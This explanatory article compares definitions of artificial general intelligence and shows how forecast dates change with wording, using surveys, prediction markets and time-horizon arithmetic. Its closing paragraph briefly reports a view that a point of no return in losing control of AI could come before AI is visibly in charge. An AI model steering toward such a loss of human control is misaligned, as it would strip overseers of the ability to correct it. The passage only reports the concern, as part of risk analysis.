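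Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and judged the claim, and acknowledges that other raters might disagree. Some probably would disagree about OpenAI's definition, for example, which gets only a partial mark for autonomy because it supposedly doesn't state a position, even though it begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". The grouping is more useful than the scores because readers can check it against the wording of each definition.

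### Doing what people do

The simplest definitions count a machine as AGI once it matches or beats people at "any" or "most" cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version that requires the machine to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations. In either case, testers choose some tasks and compare the machine's results with people's. The comparison measures practical competence only if the tasks are real work rather than exam questions.

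The main objection is that whoever makes the claim usually chooses the tasks, often after seeing what the machine can do. Suppose a machine beats people at 60 tasks out of 100. Its maker can truthfully say that it wins at most tasks, but if a critic adds 50 tasks that the machine can't do, it wins at only 40%. Defenders reply that if a machine produces expert-quality work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality ignores its obvious practical ability. This is a fair reply as long as somebody other than the maker chose the jobs.

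Some older practical tests avoid this problem by fixing the task in advance. In the coffee test, which comes from a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee machine. In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes the same courses as human students and earns a degree.

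The coffee test requires a lot of practical competence, but only at one job. Engineers might build a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen but can't do the laundry. A degree is a broader test, but much of what it covers is book knowledge, and many graduates need months of training before they are useful to an employer. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to make a broader test by listing ten very different tasks. According to the AGI Society, they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Success would stop being strong evidence once developers started training their systems for those ten tasks.

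### Replacing workers

The definition in OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Economic definitions like this one come closest to measuring practical competence, because they require AI to do actual jobs. For example, an AI that knows tax law thoroughly but can't get missing receipts from a client doesn't outperform an accountant.

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test for human-level AI. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nobody has run the full test, which would require trying machines in hundreds of occupations. Tests such as GDPval, which compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, cover only samples of the work.

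Sarma and colleagues point out that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose an economy has 70 care workers who each earn $30,000 and 30 lawyers who each earn $100,000. An AI that outperforms only the lawyers can do 30% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 59% of the wages. OpenAI could declare AGI based on the share of wages, while a critic could dispute that based on the share of jobs. As AI spreads, it could also make legal work so cheap that the work accounts for a smaller share of the economy, and the same AI might no longer do "most" of the valuable work. Some forecasters avoid this shift by fixing the list of jobs. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

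OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used a cruder economic definition, treating AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Profit also depends on prices, competition and marketing, so it is a poor measure of what a machine can do.

A more general objection is that economic value isn't a mental ability. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, even if it does the job slightly worse, and people do many difficult things that nobody pays them for, such as bringing up their own children. Defenders reply that most people care mainly about the effect on work. An economic definition does suit questions about jobs, but someone who wants to know whether a machine has a mind like ours needs another one. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does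 almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They think some of the types of AI they distinguish from AGI could arrive before it and others after.

### Levels of skill, breadth and independence

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold, with separate ratings for a system's performance and its generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a Competent system matches the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system can be narrow or general at any level. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players,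 is a Virtuoso narrow system. To count as Competent AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult across most tasks. According to Aguilera Briones, this level matches most earlier uses of the term "AGI".

Much of the distance between Emerging and Competent comes from comparing the machine with skilled adults instead of adults in general. Most adults can't translate a contract from Japanese into English, so a machine that does it badly still beats the typical adult. To count as Competent at translation, it has to match the typical translator.

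Morris and colleagues rated autonomy on a third scale, from a tool that a person controls throughout to an agent that works by itself. They kept this scale separate because people decide how much freedom to give a machine. A hospital might use an Expert system only to check doctors' diagnoses, and the system would still be rated Expert.

*Levels of AGI* favours tasks that people value in real life, so it comes closer to measuring practical competence than a set of puzzles would. However, it doesn't require physical skills, and it describes what a good set of tests should be like without supplying one. Morris and colleagues also warned that a system may perform below its true level because people don't know how to use it well, as happened when members of the public consulted models in the British medical trial. An employer would care about the performance its own staff could get from the system.

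Critics usually object that the scale has five grades of skill above "no AI" but only two of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's alternative, which has five grades of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how different those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. Finer grades of breadth would help describe a system that does all of a law firm's work but nothing else, though people would still disagree about where "general" begins.

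In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan for measuring mental abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, such as producing speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
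- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give an AI system several private tasks for each faculty, and an independent organisation would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The testers would then calculate the percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty.

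So far this is only a plan, and Burnell and colleagues' profiles are hypothetical. They found few adequate tests of metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build new tests to help fill these gaps.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores below the human median on any of their ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world situations. But most people score below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would be. A machine that scores above the median on all ten is therefore much more evenly capable than a typical person. People manage despite their weaker faculties because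 they choose work that suits them and get help with the rest.

Burnell and colleagues say that tests of mental abilities can't replace tests of the work itself. In their view, ability tests can explain why a system fails at a job, while trials of the job can show whether to deploy it. Burnell and colleagues also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. A financial adviser who reasons brilliantly but gambles with clients' savings would do well on all ten faculties and still be bad at the job.

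### Matching an educated adult's abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. In October 2025 they turned this into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They adapted ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' main model of mental abilities, and made each worth 10 points. The table shows the score in each domain as a percentage of those 10 points.

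| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| *Plain average (the AGI score)* | *27%* | *57%* |
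| *Geometric mean* | *0%* | *0%* |

Each domain combines smaller tests. In the reasoning domain, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for working out rules from examples, and none for adapting to a hidden rule from feedback alone. It scored zero on all the tests of memory storage, which include remembering the name of somebody the user introduced yesterday and applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week.

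Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills, such as movement and touch, as well as specialised, economically valuable know-how, and say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. An AI could therefore score 100% and still be unable to run a shop or wire a house. The weights also have little to do with usefulness at work. For example, planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

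The score is still relevant to work, because a serious weakness can make a machine useless even if it has the necessary skills. An assistant who forgot every client and instruction overnight would be hard to employ. Developers work around a model's forgetting by letting it reread long records of earlier work or search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions", and argue that they hide the weakness and fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

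Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier tests of this kind lack solid comparisons with people. The AGI score is meant to measure the level of an educated adult, but a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain tested, which many graduates presumably haven't. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the published descriptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different scores. They prefer hand grading to a fixed set of questions because developers can train a model on fixed questions, while graders can always write new ones.

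In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is GPT-5's score, and because that model dates from 2025, it is a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

### When strengths can't make up for a weakness

A plain average lets a model make up for a failure in one domain with high marks elsewhere. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a model with no long-term memory could still score 90%. Fourati proposed a stricter calculation in the same month, using a family of averages:

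*average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)*

Here *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the ten domain scores, and *p* controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes that product zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is zero despite its full marks in mathematics. Negative values of *p* are even stricter. Fourati calculated the average for every *p* from −1 to 1 and took the mean of the results, which he called a coherence-based measure. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%.

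Low scores affect the geometric mean much more than the plain average. Fourati imagined a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% for memory storage instead of zero. Its plain average would rise by three points, to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

This fits the idea that general intelligence requires at least some ability in every domain. But the exact 24% depends on arbitrary choices. The formula fails for negative *p* if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced each zero with a millionth of full marks. With that replacement, he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, and a value a thousand times smaller would have roughly halved it. The range of *p* matters even more, since averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would have given GPT-5 about 45%.

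Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than the plain average because it is closer to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things and can be close by chance. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on the same benchmark a few months later. On Fourati's measure, a model with zero in one of the ten domains can score at most about 38%, so the two scores no longer matched unless GPT-5.2 Pro had gained a long-term memory.

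No single way of averaging ability scores can be right for every job. A score of zero for hearing wouldn't matter for a proofreader, but it would rule out someone applying to be a telephone receptionist. Predicting practical competence from such scores would require knowing which abilities the job needs and how much of each.

### Learning to do something new

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without comparing machines to people at all. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them described an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this idea, which they called universal intelligence, as a formula:

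*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning the person or machine that chooses the actions.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, that responds to those actions and gives rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
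- *K(μ)* is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight given to the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- *Υ(π)* is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and a complex one that takes 6. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one would score 0.100, while an agent that earned 0.6 and 0.9 would score about 0.089. The first agent scores higher even though it fails completely in the complex environment.

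Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. That program's length also depends on the programming language, so a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness got around the first problem by estimating the score from a random sample of short programs, but the estimate still depends on the choice of language.

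Universal intelligence resembles practical competence in that the agent has to act and gets credit only for results. But a real office would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so the formula would give it almost no weight. The formula also doesn't specify a human level, so to define human-level AI with it, someone would have to measure people on the same scale and choose which of them to use as the standard.

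François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy as much of it as they like with more training data. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess after 100 games and another needs 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency across a range of tasks. In simplified form,

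*intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

The difficulty of generalising is how far a task differs from anything the learner has already met.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". In one type of puzzle, every closed green shape in the "before" grid is filled with yellow in the "after" grid. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The puzzles require only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so knowledge of law or history doesn't help. The testers keep some puzzles secret so that models can't memorise the answers.

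ARC Prize made a harder version of its puzzle test after AI systems beat the first one using large amounts of computing power. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computing power, solved 24% of the private puzzles.

A score on these puzzles measures only part of Chollet's definition, because testers count correct answers without accounting for the training behind them. A model that had practised on a million similar puzzles would get the same credit as a child who had never seen one. ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each attempt, which measures a different kind of efficiency. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, another version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, while the Pro version got its 54.2% at $15.72 a puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition by comparing the number of moves a system makes with the number people need.

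Critics object that the ARC-AGI puzzles may measure only skill at puzzles. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a machine that fails them must lack something. That is a good reason to take failure seriously, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes has general intelligence. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize itself cautions that mastering ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

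Learning efficiently matters at work because every job has customs and problems that a newcomer hasn't met. But a quick apprentice might score higher on Chollet's measure than an experienced electrician, who would still rewire a house better.

### Refusing to set a threshold

Some researchers think that no definition can settle the matter, because choosing what counts as intelligence also means choosing what to value. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions that show how much these choices differ. One requires AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Another, from Marcus, requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The first doesn't mention reliability, which matters a great deal to employers.

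Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. For example, people argue endlessly about whether something is art because calling it art is partly a way of praising it, so more facts about a painting won't settle the argument. People might likewise still disagree about whether a system is AGI after seeing more benchmark results.

One objection to rejecting the label "AGI" is that governments and companies sometimes need to know whether AGI exists. A law that applies once AGI exists is useless if nobody can tell whether it does. People who reject the label can reply that lawmakers should name the specific ability they are concerned about, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help.

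They go too far if they mean that the term has no content. A machine that could do any job, match adults on every mental test and learn new tasks as quickly as people do would satisfy all five of the other families of definitions, and a pocket calculator would satisfy none. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where "tall" begins, but people still use the word correctly most of the time. The term is hard to apply to systems that satisfy some definitions and not others.

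OpenAI and Microsoft have made their agreement depend less on the term. Under an April 2026 amendment, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and the remaining payments between the companies don't depend on technological milestones. The published terms give no reason for the change.

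## How far does the forecast date move when the definition changes?

Changing the definition of human-level AI can move its forecast date by a few months or by several decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 when asked about every task, and by 2116 when asked about every occupation. Other changes that sound as important, such as requiring an AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, may delay the date by less than a year.

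### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

Of the survey's respondents, 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, would become feasible. The survey defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Separately, 774 answered a question about full automation of labor, or FAOL, the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving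 on a jury.

Neither question is limited to office work, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*.

The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a bigger difference, changing the date by at least 56 years in every survey.

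The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate all the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. If those researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are later than those the whole field would give.

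### Why such similar questions get such different answers

The gap is odd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, except those that specifically require a human. Full automation of labor should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, or only slightly later. Grace and colleagues found the result surprising and wrote that they did not know what explained it, though they suggested several possibilities.

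One possible explanation is that the respondents didn't think of the two events as closely connected. Small differences between the questions may also have mattered. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for wars or bans. But this would explain a gap of 69 years only if they considered such disruptions very likely.

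The order of the questions could have had a larger effect. The people in the occupations group first estimated dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last that machines could take over, and estimate a date for that too. Only then did they estimate a date for all jobs. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for "every occupation" than someone who hasn't. The people asked about "every task" had no such prompt, and may have pictured many tasks that computers can nearly do already.

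The word "task" may suggest something easier than a job, because somebody has already decided what needs doing, whereas a person in a job also has to notice problems, set priorities and deal with the consequences. If respondents had this in mind, part of the gap reflects how much they think practical competence adds to a list of separate skills. The survey had no question about this, so this explanation is a guess.

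*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the forecast for tasks, the earlier of the two, had been reported far more widely than the forecast for occupations. Adamczewski preferred to treat the two questions as attempts to ask about the same thing, so he combined the answers. After some other changes to the analysis, his combined date for the 2023 survey was 2073. Combining the answers prevents anybody from picking the date they like best, but if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

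### Asking for a year or for a probability

The forecast date also depends on how people are asked about the same event. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the probability that the event would happen within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

In 2023, respondents asked to name a number of years expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, or about 2040. Those asked to give probabilities expected it in 34 years, or about 2057. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports figures of 29 and 46 years for the previous survey, so the difference was 17 years both times. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups very probably held the same range of opinions. The 2047 date comes from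 combining both groups' answers.

The effect also appears for single occupations, such as Adamczewski's example of shop assistants. Among people asked for probabilities, the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among those asked to name a year, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

We don't know which group's answers are closer to what people believe, and many respondents may have had no firm belief before taking the survey. We therefore have little reason to attach much importance to a five-year difference between two surveys with differently framed questions.

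### What the combined date hides

Grace and colleagues produced a single forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years directly would not have made sense, because a few people gave enormous numbers. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

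Averaging probabilities can also mislead when people fall into opposing camps. Suppose that five researchers give chances of 0%, 0%, 10%, 90% and 100% that machines will be able to do every job by 2080. The average is 40%, which isn't close to anybody's opinion, and the median is 10%. The real answers about occupations were split in roughly this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. The year 2116 is when the two groups' probabilities average 50%, which can happen even if few respondents thought that date was likely.

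The same analysis gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2051 and an 80% chance by 2843. A reader who sees only the middle date will miss that there is a serious chance it happens within a few decades and that many researchers think it is centuries away.

### Most or all

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. In 2016, AI Impacts used the same name for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date was 2061.

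The definitions differ in three ways. "Most" became "every", "at least as well as" became "better than", and the machine also had to be cheaper. The surveys went to different people as well, so we can't tell how much of the 21 years comes from each change. But a simple example shows why replacing "most" with "every" can make such a large difference. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master five kinds of work in these invented years:

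| Kind of work | Year |
|---|---|
| Writing software | 2027 |
| Preparing a small firm's accounts | 2028 |
| Managing a shop | 2032 |
| Rewiring an old house | 2045 |
| Looking after a frail person at home | 2060 |

The forecaster expects machines to be able to do most of this work in 2032, when they master the third kind, and all of it in 2060. The same forecast therefore gives dates 28 years apart under the two definitions. New evidence can also move one date without moving the other. If slow progress in robotics delayed home care until 2090, the date for "all" would move by 30 years and the date for "most" wouldn't change. If machines turned out to be able to manage shops in 2029, only the date for "most" would move.

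Uncertainty widens the difference further. Suppose instead that the forecaster gives each of the five kinds of work a 50% chance of being automatable by 2040, and that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. There are 32 equally likely combinations of successes and failures. Machines can do at least three of the five in 16 of them, so the chance of "most" by 2040 is 50%. They can do all five in only one combination, so the chance of "all" is about 3%. To give "all" a 50% chance, the forecaster would have to be about 87% confident about each kind of work, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5.

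The 3% figure depends on the five kinds of work being unrelated. Suppose instead that a single breakthrough, such as an AI that learns any job as quickly as a person does, would make all five possible, and that none will be possible without it. The chance of "all" is then the same as the chance of "most", 50%. Someone who believes that one general ability is behind most human work should therefore give similar dates for "most" and "all", while someone who thinks each job requires its own know-how should give dates that are far apart.

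### Targets that somebody can check

The prediction site Metaculus tries to avoid vague wording by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event has happened. It has two well-known questions about AGI. For "weakly general AI", one system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used in the Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which takes some common sense
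- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn to explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The question about the "first general AI system" sets a harder standard. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound. It also has to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to a suitable robot, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those in job interviews.

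In Metaculus's list of AGI questions from late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. The four-year gap presumably reflects the model car and the tougher conversation, because exams and short programming problems are now easy for leading models. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts had moved from about 50 years away to about five years after 2025, even for criteria that include robotics.

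These rules make it possible to settle a bet, but they don't require the system to do any job. A machine could pass the SAT, hold a conversation and build the car without being able to look after a shop for a week. A very useful machine could also fail because nobody has trained it on an old video game.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a more demanding target, in which AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median forecast date was 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

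Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before then that AGI exists. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is about a 40% chance overall (half of 80%), so the date with an overall chance of 50% is later than 2050. This is approximate, since each figure is a median and may come from a different person, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

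A much looser definition produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including some for which it wasn't trained. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031. The poll is small, and people who answer an online poll may not be typical of the field, but doing "a wide range" of tasks is also far easier than doing every non-physical occupation.

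### When one occupation is enough

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is most interested in when AI will start to speed up its own development, so it uses milestones that don't require AI to master all jobs. One is the automated coder, which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

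AI can reach this target while the engineers still have work to do. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a month with its engineers and AI together, 20 with the engineers alone, and 25 with AI alone. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so AI has reached the target, even though keeping the engineers quadruples the company's output.

Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in August that the project's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

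The project made a bigger change in November, and Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the new forecasts. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research but not necessarily anything else, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Forecaster Eli Lifland had previously expected it in about 2030. An AI that can take over AI research must also be able to write the software for it, so the November forecast suggests an earlier date for the automated coder than mid-2028. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

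The table below compares the targets. The last column gives the date by which each event is forecast to have a 50% chance of happening, except for the Cybernews poll, where it gives the median respondent's expected date.

| Target | Who gave the forecast, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Lifland, November 2026 | 2027 |
| A company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Mid-2028 |
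| One system passes four tests ("weakly general AI") | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Cybernews poll, October 2026 | About 2029–2031 |
| One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI does most professions as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–2013 | 2040 |
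| AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2098 |

Definitions that include more kinds of work generally get later dates. But the table can't show exactly how much each definition adds, because different people made the forecasts at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date for non-physical work than the AI Impacts respondents gave for every task, including physical ones. This may be partly because the institute set a higher standard, comparing AI with people near the top of each profession, and partly because its panel was more cautious. The two AI Impacts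 questions are the best evidence of the effect of wording, because the respondents came from the same pool and took the same survey at the same time.

### Requiring more reliable success

We can estimate the effect of a higher success rate from METR's time horizons, which give the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so AI reaches any given length later if it has to succeed 80% of the time. If horizons grow exponentially, the delay is

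*delay = log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon) × doubling time*

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that it takes for the 80% horizon to grow as long as the 50% horizon is now.

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about four hours at 80%. Closing that fourfold gap takes two doublings, or 178 days at METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days. If human-level AI means completing two-day software tasks half the time, Mythos already qualified in spring 2026, and requiring an 80% success rate moves the date about six months later.

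The calculation assumes that both horizons keep growing at the same rate and that the doubling time stays constant. The 16-hour figure is also only a lower limit. If the true figure were 32 hours, the ratio would be 8 and the delay about nine months. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, two doublings would take 14 months.

Stricter standards add longer delays. We can roughly estimate these delays from the curve that METR fits to a model's results, if we assume the curve's slope makes the 50% horizon four times the 80% horizon.

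| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Delay if horizons double every 89 days | Delay if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 6 months | 14 months |
| 95% | 4.2 | 12 months | 2.5 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 19 months | 4 years |

The figures for 99% are especially uncertain because METR can't yet check that end of the curve, but the delays are surprisingly short. Even if the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, fast exponential growth would make up the difference in under two years.

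That conclusion depends on AI improving as fast at real work as it does on METR's tasks. Naam estimates that AI's time horizons are 41 times longer on benchmarks than in real work at Google. Closing that gap would take about 5.4 doublings, or 16 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds slower growth at work, and if horizons there doubled only once a year, closing the gap would take more than five years. A forecast for "80% success on real tasks" may therefore give a much later date than one for "80% success on METR's tasks".

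The formula cannot be used for work outside the trend. For example, doublings in the length of software tasks cannot be used to predict when a robot will be able to wash a frail person safely. This is the main reason adding more kinds of work to the definition can move a forecast by decades, while raising the required success rate on software tasks may move it by months.

### From the first machine to a changed world

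Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three stages that forecasters often confuse: AI becomes technically capable of something, people deploy it, and eventually it transforms society. For example, a system that can do a small firm's accounts might exist in 2027. Most small firms might not use one until 2035, once the software is easy to install and insurers agree to cover its mistakes. The number of bookkeepers might fall sharply only in the 2040s, as older ones retire and nobody replaces them. A forecast of when AI will replace bookkeepers could therefore refer to 2027, 2035 or the 2040s.

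The 2023 AI Impacts survey used an even earlier stage for individual tasks, such as building a payment website. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it within a year "if they chose to", so a task could count as feasible before anyone had tried to automate it.

Mowshowitz distinguishes further dates that matter to people worried about losing control of AI. One is when humans stop contributing meaningfully to AI research. Another is the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. He thinks this point could come before AI is visibly in charge, so someone waiting for obvious changes in society might notice too late.

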